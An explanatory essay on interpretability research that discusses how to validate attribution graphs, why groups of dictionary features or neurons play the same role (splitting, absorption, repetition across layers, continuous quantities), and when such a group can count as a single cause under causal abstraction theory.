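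Milder interventions can also work. Patel and colleagues used constrained patching on groups for the intermediate state or country in questions about capitals. Turning the group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, including on questions that Gemma-2-2B had initially got wrong. Because the factors were only 0 and 2, the effects are probably better evidence of the groups' ordinary role than those from a factor of −5 or 10 would be.

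Researchers also choose which range of layers to hold fixed. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features mostly affect the answer through groups in layer 13 and beyond. A range that ends too early misses some of what the features write, while one that ends too late covers the groups that were supposed to respond. As the range is extended, the effect on the logit should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink towards the end of the model.

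Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the logit most for each group they steered on the acronym prompt. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the layer where the group has finished writing and the next groups haven't yet responded. But each reported effect is therefore the largest from several attempts, so it probably overstates the group's effect at an end layer chosen in advance. Hanna and colleagues chose layers 16 to 21 because the range had to end late enough for all the features they steered to have an effect.

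### How often the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests that don't require a researcher to choose which links to check. In one, they turned off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the downstream features changed. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting with the feature's own, a choice they call arbitrary. They then compared the changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features.

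The Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.72. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features will be affected most. But influence is computed from absolute values, so the correlation can't show whether the graph correctly predicts that a feature will rise or fall. Some of the agreement probably also comes from direct edges, which are nearly certain to pass. A correlation restricted to pairs without a direct edge would be a better test of the graph's longer paths.

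A related test measured how much turning off each feature changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence along all paths predicted this effect better than its direct edges to the output, and both predicted it better than its activation alone. This supports pruning by influence and suggests that the graph's indirect paths correspond to something in the original model.

In a more general test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the activations at one token position in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. One layer after the disturbance, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. The similarity one layer after the disturbance ranged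 from about 0.6 to 0.8 across the layers and types of disturbance they tried on the 18-layer model.

The discrepancies grew significantly over further layers. The size of the change deviated even more than its direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales its activations after a disturbance while the local replacement model keeps the divisors from before it. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction, so the problem isn't specific to cross-layer features.

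These figures apply to single features and to the whole state of a layer, not to links between supernodes. They suggest that links between supernodes a few layers apart are more trustworthy than links that span most of the model, but they don't give an error rate for either.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems hard to reconcile with how often the steering experiments succeed. The design of the experiments probably explains part of this. Researchers steer many features together, often at the layer with the largest effect, and mainly check whether other groups move in the expected direction. A diagram could pass this test even if its link strengths were wrong or its groups included features that had no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". They write that they would ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect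 any other feature, but so far their predictions are reasonably good only for the next few layers.

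## Why do many features play the same role, and would another dictionary avoid it?

Researchers steer features in groups because a concept rarely has just one feature. In the Dallas graph, at least six features represent "capital". Ameisen and colleagues say there are a few possible explanations for why so many features in a graph have similar roles, and that grouping helps whichever is right.

How we should interpret a group of features depends on why they play the same role. If the dictionary split one concept into pieces, grouping puts them back together, and a better dictionary might make that unnecessary. But an accurate dictionary will still need several features if the model itself repeats a step or carries it out in several parts.

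### Splitting one concept into several features

Feature splitting happens when a dictionary has several narrow features for a concept and no general one. Ameisen and colleagues tested for it with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A general "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found no feature that was.

The features were also less general in larger dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing* compares five dictionary sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million features. In the smallest dictionary, one feature was active on six of the twelve prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

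The training objective helps to explain this. As well as penalising inaccurate reconstructions, it adds a penalty for active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector the feature writes, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so any strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, regardless of its exact activation.

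Suppose the model is about to output "during" in a text about a war. A general "say 'during'" feature and a general "war" feature would together add about $2\lambda$. A single feature for "say 'during' in a text about war" could reconstruct the same activations and add only $\lambda$.

Specific features make this saving but take up more of the dictionary. Covering ten words in ten kinds of context takes either 20 general features, ten for the words and ten for the contexts, or 100 specific ones, one for each combination. A small dictionary doesn't have room for every combination, which probably explains why features get narrower as dictionaries grow.

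The "during" test covers one word and twelve prompts, so it shows that splitting happens but not how common it is. Splitting alone also can't explain groups. If a concept split into features that never overlapped, only one would be active on any prompt, and there would be nothing to group. The features in a group have to overlap, as the three for "Digital" do in the acronym graph.

The test is more useful for explaining why a group may not carry over to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that different subsets of a category can be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises. For example, boxes labelled "say 'during'" in two diagrams could have no features in common.

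They also accept that each narrow feature may represent something interpretable, such as a distinct kind of context in which "during" is the right word. But researchers usually want to explain why the model said "during", and the features describe something more specific.

### Absorption: a general feature with holes

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

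The same penalty can cause this. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so suppose the model represents "punctuation mark" with a direction $p$ and adds a direction $c$ when the mark is a comma. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is then $p$ for a full stop and $p + c$ for a comma.

The natural dictionary has a punctuation feature that writes $p$ and a comma feature that writes $c$, and both are active on a comma. But a comma feature that writes $p + c$ can reconstruct the comma alone, as long as the punctuation feature stays off. The punctuation feature can manage this by reading the activations along $p - c$:

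$$(p - c) \cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 0$$

The feature is on for full stops and off for commas. Both dictionaries give a perfect reconstruction, but the one with this gap has only one active feature on a comma, so its sparsity penalty is lower.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates the effect on artificial data in which narrow "child" features appear only with their general "parent". A standard sparse autoencoder had exactly enough features to represent them all, but the parent's feature stayed off when a child was active.

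In an attribution graph, this could make one mechanism look like two. Suppose a dictionary had a "city in Texas" feature that was active for every Texas city except Dallas, which had its own feature. On a prompt about Dallas, a researcher would find only the Dallas feature, and turning off the general feature would do nothing because it was already off. On the same prompt about Houston, the general feature would be active. The researcher might conclude that the model processes the two cities differently, when the difference is only in the dictionary.

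Putting the Dallas feature and the general feature under the same label fixes this if the researcher notices the hole. Absorption explains why researchers who compare prompts need to group features of different breadths. It doesn't explain why a single graph has so many similar features, because it leaves fewer features active on a prompt.

### Repeating a signal across layers

In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", seven Copenhagen features activate one another in sequence. Here the model itself may be writing the same signal repeatedly, because a signal written at an early layer tends to fade.

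The fading comes from growth in the residual stream, whose length increases exponentially from layer to layer in many transformers. Heimersheim and Turner observed this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in their own 18-layer model. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that the growth makes room for new information, because a layer can write something larger instead of erasing what is already there. Each layer reads a normalised version of the stream, so old information shrinks relative to the new.

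If the stream grew by 20% per layer, for example, a signal from ten layers earlier would have only $1/1.2^{10} \approx 16\%$ of its original share. To keep "Copenhagen" readable by later layers, the model has to write it repeatedly, and per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition.

A cross-layer transcoder can merge these features into one. On a prompt built as an analogy between capitals, the average path through the graph had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to read, and they have fewer links where a missing feature could stop the researcher from tracing the signal further back.

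However, amplification can't be the main reason for the groups in Anthropic's graphs, since those graphs already use cross-layer transcoders. The "say D_" group still has six features, and even the simplified Copenhagen diagram has three Copenhagen features, all at layer 1. Amplification probably matters more in graphs made with per-layer transcoders or neurons.

However, the shorter graph hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the activations, the per-layer version matched the original more closely one layer later, as measured by normalised squared error. But over several layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer versions.

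### Covering a continuous quantity

Some quantities that a model represents vary smoothly, such as the size of a number or the length of a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a counting task in terms of manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces. If a model represents a quantity as a position along a curve, a dictionary of separate features can only cover that curve in pieces.

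Suppose a model placed the numbers from 0 to 99 evenly around a circle of radius 1. A feature turns on when the activation along its direction exceeds a threshold, so it covers one arc of the circle. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature pointing at 92 would be active for the 15 numbers from 85 to 99, and covering the circle would take at least seven features. With a threshold of 0.99, the feature would be active for only five numbers, and covering the circle would take at least 20 features.

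The arcs will usually overlap, so the number 92 might activate several features that all mean "roughly 92". A researcher would naturally group them. Unlike the "during" features, these features wouldn't correspond to different contexts, and the boundaries between them could be arbitrary. A smaller dictionary would have wider arcs but still no single feature for the whole quantity.

The addition features give this idea some support. Ameisen and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a few directions in a model's activations that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those directions preserved much of the model's performance on addition. The cross-layer features look like high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

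Ameisen and colleagues warn that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They suspect that some of the less important ones, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are artefacts of a periodic representation. But a periodic representation can't be the whole explanation for addition, because periodic waves don't describe some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95.

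### Computations that need several features

Some narrow features are necessary for the model's computation. Haiku has separate features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8, and both promote features for "say a number ending in 5". Merging them into one "the digits add up to 15" feature would simplify the graph, but no single feature could compute that directly from the two digits.

The reason is that a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. If $g(x, y)$ is the total input that a feature receives from the digits $x$ and $y$, then

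$$g(6,9) + g(7,8) = g(6,8) + g(7,9)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 6+9 and 7+8, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would also be active for 6+8 or 7+9, which end in 4 and 6.

The model therefore needs an intermediate step with several features before it can represent the last digit of the sum. A researcher could still group these features in a general diagram of how the model adds. But the grouped features would do different jobs on different inputs, so a dictionary with only one feature in their place would misrepresent the computation.

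### Choosing a different size of dictionary

The causes differ enough that no single change to the dictionary addresses them all. The entries below are inferences from how each alternative works, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Alternative | Splitting | Absorption | Repetition across layers | Continuous quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionary | Reduces it | Probably reduces it | No help | Fewer, coarser pieces |
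| Cross-layer transcoder | No help | No help | Merges much of it | No help |
| Meta-SAE | Can link the pieces afterwards | Can reveal it | No help within one layer's dictionary | May link neighbouring pieces |
| Matryoshka dictionary | Adds general features | Reduces it | No help | Coarse and fine pieces side by side |
| Neurons | No dictionary to cause it | No dictionary to cause it | No help | No help |

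None of these alternatives removes the features that a computation needs.

A smaller dictionary is the simplest option, but it captures less of the model, so error nodes would account for more of the computation in its graphs. Reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but it is still substantial in the largest ones. The 10-million-feature dictionary for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The 30-million-feature dictionary for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active.

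Features from larger dictionaries also scored better on two automated tests of interpretability. In one, Claude saw the top examples for two randomly chosen features and had to guess which feature a new example belonged to. This test probably doesn't penalise splitting, because narrow features may be easier to recognise and two features picked at random from millions will rarely be near-duplicates.

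The smaller dictionary, with 300,000 features, had no general "during" feature; its broadest one was inactive on half the prompts. A still smaller dictionary might have a general one, but it would lack features for many other concepts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports two experiments that cast doubt on the idea of an ideal dictionary size, at which each feature is one basic concept and no concept is missing.

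The first, called stitching, inserts features from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improve the smaller autoencoder's performance, so they carry information that it lacked. Others can replace features in it that behave similarly, so they are new versions of features it already had.

Leask's other experiment uses a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the output vectors of another autoencoder's features. It approximates each vector by combining a few shared components. Many features decomposed into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. As an invented example, a feature for "'during' in a text about war" might split into a "during" component and a "war" component.

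The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and the features of the larger one aren't basic units. Leask advises looking for other ways to find such units or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. These results are for sparse autoencoders and may not transfer exactly to cross-layer transcoders, but the "during" test suggests that transcoders have the same problem.

Ameisen and colleagues mention meta-SAEs as a way to unify related features after training. Features that share a component would be natural candidates for a group, and a researcher could reuse the components across prompts. But a meta-SAE compares features only by the vectors they write, and features that belong together on a prompt, like the three for "Digital", may not write similar ones. A feature can also share components with several groups, so a researcher would still have to decide which component matters for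 the explanation.

### Hierarchical dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that ordinary dictionaries are flat. Interpretable concepts exist at several levels of abstraction, and researchers want different levels at different times. They expect a solution to need a hierarchical dictionary, in which general and specific features coexist, and suggest that Matryoshka sparse autoencoders may help.

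Like the nested Russian dolls, a Matryoshka dictionary contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Its features have a fixed order. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activations reasonably well by themselves, then a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the reconstruction loss is

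$$L_{rec} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the chosen list lengths. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to a recommender system's representations of items, uses ten lengths from 5 to 50. Early features tend to be general because only a few of them have to describe everything.

The punctuation example shows how this discourages absorption. Put the punctuation feature first and the comma feature second, and require a good reconstruction from the first feature alone as well as from both. Now consider a comma, whose activation is $p + c$:

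- If the comma feature has absorbed the punctuation feature, the first feature is off, so its reconstruction is zero and its error is $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$. The full reconstruction has no error.
- If the punctuation feature stays on and writes $p$, its error is $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$. The comma feature adds $c$, so the full reconstruction again has no error.

Keeping the general feature on reduces the error by 1 but adds one active feature, so it is the better option as long as the sparsity penalty for one feature is below 1. In an ordinary autoencoder, the extra feature adds the same penalty without reducing the error.

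*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the method avoided absorption on artificial data where the standard autoencoder failed. The paper also examines a small four-layer model trained on children's stories and runs benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B. The artificial data is the clearest test because the researchers knew the true features in advance, but it is also the most favourable, since its features form a tidy hierarchy in which each child always appears with its parent. In real text, "during" might belong under words about time, prepositions and the style of history books at once, and it is less clear how a single ordered list would represent that.

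The levels also depend partly on the list lengths the researcher chooses. A concept could be general enough to appear in the first 10,000 features of one dictionary but appear only in the first 50,000 of another.

A hierarchical dictionary could make it easier to group features in attribution graphs, but wouldn't make grouping unnecessary. On the Dallas prompt, it might have a general Texas feature and more specific ones for Texan cities and Texan law, all active together. More features could then play the same role on the prompt, because absorption would no longer switch the general ones off. The researcher would still have to decide whether to draw one box or three. But a general feature would be more likely to appear again on the next prompt about Texas, making the two graphs easier to compare.

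Nested dictionaries also don't reduce repetition across layers unless researchers combine them with a cross-layer design. They don't help much with continuous quantities either, because they would still have many features for narrow arcs alongside a few for wide ones.

### Using neurons instead

Another option is to use neurons directly, without a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are a better starting point than most researchers assumed. This seems to conflict with the original reason for using features, which was that neurons respond to many unrelated things.

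They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences that require the verb to agree with the subject. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the gap survives:

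$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept parts}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap, and "nothing" means every component is set to its average. If the gap were 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing kept and 3.8 with the chosen neurons kept, faithfulness would be 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing the chosen neurons and checking that the gap disappeared.

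Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. They got the number this low by making two changes. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, which mixes all its neurons together, and measuring the neurons before they are mixed reduced the number of components needed by a factor of about 100. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which freezes attention patterns and normalisation divisors much as an attribution graph does, then closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

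This conflicts with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But the two teams tested different things. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team never reported the simpler test of running the same tracing method on unmodified neurons. Arora and colleagues, in turn, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, and needing few neurons to control a verb doesn't mean that each neuron is easy to understand.

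Using neurons does have practical advantages, since it leaves no reconstruction error and requires no dictionary training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

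A neuron graph still needs grouping. Arora and colleagues traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model and got 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
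|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The neuron groups are as mixed as the feature groups. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The "capital" group includes an English-specific neuron, a multilingual one and one for Washington, D.C. The neurons may be spread across layers partly because of the kind of repetition that cross-layer transcoders merge.

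Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Arora and colleagues chose a separate steering factor for each group, between −4 and 4, so the results are stronger evidence of what the groups can do than of how much they normally contribute.

Arora and colleagues steered a single neuron, the most influential member of the "say a capital" group, on 50 questions about state capitals, using factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. So a group can have several members even when one of them is enough to change the answer.

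Dictionary features from one model and neurons from another had to be grouped in nearly the same way. Feature splitting and absorption come from training a dictionary, so they can't explain why neurons need grouping. This counts against the idea that supernodes only correct problems that the dictionary introduces, though it doesn't settle whether the group is the right causal level. Features and neurons may also need grouping for different reasons. A dictionary may split a concept that the model represents as one thing, while superposition may spread the same concept over many neurons.

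Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them. They try to develop one in *ADAG*.

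## When can a group of features count as a single cause?

A supernode diagram treats each box as one thing, but different combinations of the features inside it can produce the same total activation. If some combinations led the model to say "Austin" and others didn't, the total would have no definite effect on the answer.

### Setting a total without setting its parts

Spirtes and Scheines explain the problem with a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that total cholesterol is linked to heart disease and recommend lowering it. They don't know that total cholesterol combines HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

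| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could lower their risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't help much, because about 61% of them have heart disease, which matches neither result.

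A randomised trial may not reveal the problem. If the drug being tested raises HDL and lowers LDL, the trial will show a risk of 10%, and the researchers won't be able to tell from the data that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol with a risk of 80%. According to Spirtes and Scheines, the most informative answer without further evidence is the whole range of possible effects.

A total can also have a definite effect on one thing and not on another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 30% for both ways of reaching a medium total, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But another disease depends only on HDL, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. Setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease, because HDL could be either low or high.

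Steering a supernode by multiplying every member feature's activation by the same factor changes the total activation but keeps the proportions that the prompt produced. The experiment gives a clean result for those proportions, but the result might not carry over to a prompt that activates the same features to the same total in different proportions.

A total has a definite effect only if every way of reaching it has the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines point out that in their example this happens only when the probabilities take particular values, a coincidence that methods of causal inference usually assume does not occur. For features, it might not be a coincidence. If a dictionary split one concept into several features that write nearly the same vector, those features would naturally have similar effects. But features that a researcher grouped because their top examples are similar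 could have quite different effects.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. It requires a map from each state of the detailed model to a state of the simple one. For a supernode, the map might add up the activations of its features.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the test as a comparison of two procedures. In the first, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and summarise the result. In the second, we summarise the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. If both procedures give the same result for every permitted intervention, the simple model is an exact summary of the detailed one.

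Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write this condition as

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(M_I)) = \text{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})$$

Here $M$ is the detailed model and $M^*$ is the simple one. $I$ is an intervention on the detailed model, and $\omega(I)$ is the matching intervention on the simple one. "Solve" gives the values of all the variables after the model has run, and $\tau$ summarises them.

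Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 people voting after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33 (one might be older, wealthy voters), and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements the same way. A simpler model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group. It can predict the winner because the result depends only on how many people voted each way.

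The simple model can't predict what happens if someone changes only the third voter's vote, because this doesn't fix the group's total. It can represent an intervention only if the intervention fixes the value of a whole group. Likewise, a supernode diagram can't represent setting one Texas feature to zero unless the researcher also specifies the activations of the others.

Beckers and Halpern think that the most useful form in practice will be what they call constructive abstraction. Each detailed variable goes into one group or into a set of leftovers, and each group's value depends only on its own members. Geiger and colleagues break this down into three operations, all of which have counterparts in supernode diagrams:

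- **Marginalisation** leaves some variables out, as annotators do with most of the features in a graph.
- **Variable merge** combines several variables into one, as when six features become "say D_".
- **Value merge** treats several settings as the same, as when a researcher records only a group's total.

Researchers make the first two choices openly, because readers can see which features are in each box. The third choice, which causes the problem with cholesterol, is easy to overlook.

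Groups that share members create a different problem. Beckers and Halpern consider a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a simple model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the variables can't be set independently. For example, nobody can make the upper half entirely black and the left half entirely white. A Texan law feature that appeared in both a "Texas" box and a "law" box would create the same problem.

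The loops that merging features can create are less of a concern. Geiger and colleagues say abstraction generally creates loops, but their definition allows models that have them, so a loop alone doesn't disqualify a grouping.

How informative an abstraction is depends on which interventions it must predict correctly. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example in which two unrelated models, each with only one possible starting condition and no allowed interventions, count as exact transformations of each other under the loosest definition they consider. A supernode diagram that passes a test on one prompt with one steering factor has met a stricter standard than this, but still a narrow one.

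### A sum that works for one effect but not another

An invented example shows what the test requires of a group. Suppose that a group has two features with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, which affect two downstream features as follows:

$$y = 2a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad z = a_1 + 3a_2$$

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Sum | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

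The sum is a valid group variable for $y$. A simple model with $y = 2 \times \text{sum}$ gives 8 in every row, so the two routes agree. But no simple model can predict $z$ from the sum, because a sum of 4 leads to 6 in one row and 10 in another. If activations can't be negative, $z$ could be anywhere from 4 to 12 when the sum is 4.

A different summary, $a_1 + 3a_2$, would work for $z$ but not for $y$. No weighted sum works for both, because $y$ and $z$ together determine $a_1$ and $a_2$ exactly. A summary that preserved both effects would therefore have to keep all the information about the two features.

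The members don't need equal weights, though. If the effects were $y = 2a_1 + 4a_2$ and $z = a_1 + 2a_2$, the second feature would have twice the effect of the first on both targets. With the group variable $g = a_1 + 2a_2$, we would then have $y = 2g$ and $z = g$.

In general, one weighted sum can stand for a group when its members' outgoing weights are proportional across all targets. If $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from member $s$ to target $t$, it must be possible to write

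$$w_{s \to t} = u_s v_t$$

where $u_s$ depends only on the member and $v_t$ only on the target. The group variable is then $g = \sum_s u_s a_s$, and the group's direct effect on target $t$ is $v_t g$. A plain sum requires the stricter condition that all members have the same weight to any given target.

This condition suits attribution graphs because direct effects in the local replacement model are linear. A researcher could check it without an experiment by dividing each edge by its source's activation and comparing the resulting weights. The check covers only direct effects on a single prompt, since the weights include that prompt's attention patterns.

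Grouping the targets can make the condition easier to meet. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, many causes have linear effects on many outcomes, and the average outcome depends only on the average cause as long as each cause's weights add up to the same number. For example, if two targets receive inputs $y = 3a_1 + a_2$ and $z = a_1 + 3a_2$, each feature's weights add up to 4, so $y + z = 4(a_1 + a_2)$. The sum of the features predicts the combined input to the two targets but not the input to each one.

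Activation thresholds can undo this. Suppose that both targets have a threshold of 5 and no other inputs. With $a_1 = a_2 = 2$, each target receives 8, and their total activation is 16. With $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 0$, the targets receive 12 and 4, so the second stays off and the total is 12, even though the source group's sum is still 4. This problem doesn't arise when the weights to each separate target are proportional, because the group variable then determines the group's contribution to every target.

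### How the practice compares with the standard

Ameisen and colleagues generally require grouped features to have same-sign effects, which is a much weaker condition than proportional weights. In the first invented example, both features promote both targets, so they meet the same-sign condition, but their sum still can't predict $z$.

The condition on signs supports a weaker claim. If every member promotes a target, raising some members' activations and lowering none can't directly reduce the target's input. So "Texas promotes saying Austin" may be correct even when the size of the effect can't be predicted from a single number for Texas. But a higher total activation doesn't guarantee a larger effect. If the activations change from (1, 3) to (5, 0), their sum rises from 4 to 5 while $z$ falls from 10 to 5.

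Steering with a single factor can't expose this because it moves the group in only one direction. If the activations start at (3, 1), a factor of $M$ changes them to $(3M, M)$, which gives $y = 8M$ and $z = 6M$. Both effects are exact multiples of the sum, so the group appears to pass. It would also appear to pass if the activations started at (1, 3), but $z$ would then be 2.5 times the sum instead of 1.5 times.

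A better test would change the features' relative activations while keeping their total fixed, for example by raising one Texas feature and lowering another by the same amount. If the sum is the right group variable, the downstream groups and the answer should stay the same. If a weighted sum is right instead, the researcher would need to balance the changes using its weights.

Such a test might be stricter than necessary. If two features always rise and fall in the same proportion, their total has a definite effect on every input the model actually receives, even if their outgoing weights are very different. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to group features that promote one another, which probably helps, since changing one will tend to move the others in the same direction. But suppressing a group further back in the graph can still change the proportions, as turning off "Dallas" did in the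 earlier example with two Texas features. Scaling both Texas features equally wouldn't show the effect of changing their proportions.

### When the summary is only roughly right

Real features will rarely have exactly proportional weights, so a useful standard has to allow some error. If $z = 2.9a_1 + 3.1a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 4$, then $z$ is between 11.6 and 12.4, and predicting 12 would be wrong by at most about 3%. With the original weights of 1 and 3, the best single prediction would be 8, and it could be wrong by as much as 4.

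The size of the error also depends on which mixes of features occur. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both stayed between 1.9 and 2.1 whenever their sum was 4, $z$ would stay between 7.8 and 8.2 even with the original weights. A grouping that is accurate on one set of prompts could therefore be inaccurate on another.

Geiger and colleagues include approximate abstraction in their theory and use interchange interventions to measure it. A researcher runs the detailed model on one input, records some of its internal values, and inserts them into a run on a different input. The simple model predicts the resulting output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the detailed model's output matches the prediction.

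In the capitals example, the simple model would have a variable for the state, which determines the capital. To test this, a researcher would replace the Texas activations in the Dallas run with the California activations from the Oakland prompt, and the model should answer "Sacramento". So the "Texas" box in the diagram is more like one value of a variable than a variable itself. Hanna and colleagues' California experiment was similar, but it multiplied the recorded values by 10, which goes well beyond a plain swap.

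Interchange interventions use mixes of activations that some real input produces, which addresses one weakness of scaling. But the accuracy score usually counts only the final answer, so a grouping could score perfectly while badly predicting the sizes of the intermediate effects, as long as the errors never changed the answer.

### Starting from the effects

To make a supernode, a researcher chooses a group of features and then checks what the group does. Causal feature learning, which Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona developed for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), reverses this order. The detailed variables are pixels, and nobody knows in advance which larger patterns matter, so the method constructs causal variables from the pixels instead of choosing them from a list of candidates.

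The rule is to merge two detailed states if manipulating the system into either one has the same effect on the outcome. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the method to data about people and uses the same condition, which in symbols is

$$P(Y \mid do(x_1)) = P(Y \mid do(x_2))$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are detailed states, $Y$ is the outcome, and "do" means that someone sets the state instead of observing it. Each resulting class of states becomes one value of the new variable. This grouping fits the idea of proportionality, that a cause should include everything that makes a difference to the effect and nothing else.

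In the first cholesterol example, each of the four combinations of HDL and LDL leads to a different risk, so the method merges nothing. In the second version, it merges the two ways of reaching a medium total, but only if the outcome is heart disease. For the two-feature group, it merges states with the same sum if the outcome is $y$, and states with the same value of $a_1 + 3a_2$ if the outcome is $z$. If the outcome is both $y$ and $z$, it keeps every state separate.

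*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), by the same three researchers, accepts that the new variables may be barely coarser than the originals, or no coarser. In its example of a badly chosen variable, the same manipulation produces the outcome with probability 0.8 or 0, depending on whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

The choice of outcome largely determines which activations can be merged. If the outcome is only whether the model's top answer is "Austin", there are at most two classes, the activations that lead to "Austin" and those that don't. If the outcome includes the exact activation of every downstream feature, it may be impossible to merge any. A group might therefore have a definite effect on the answer but not on the other boxes in its diagram.

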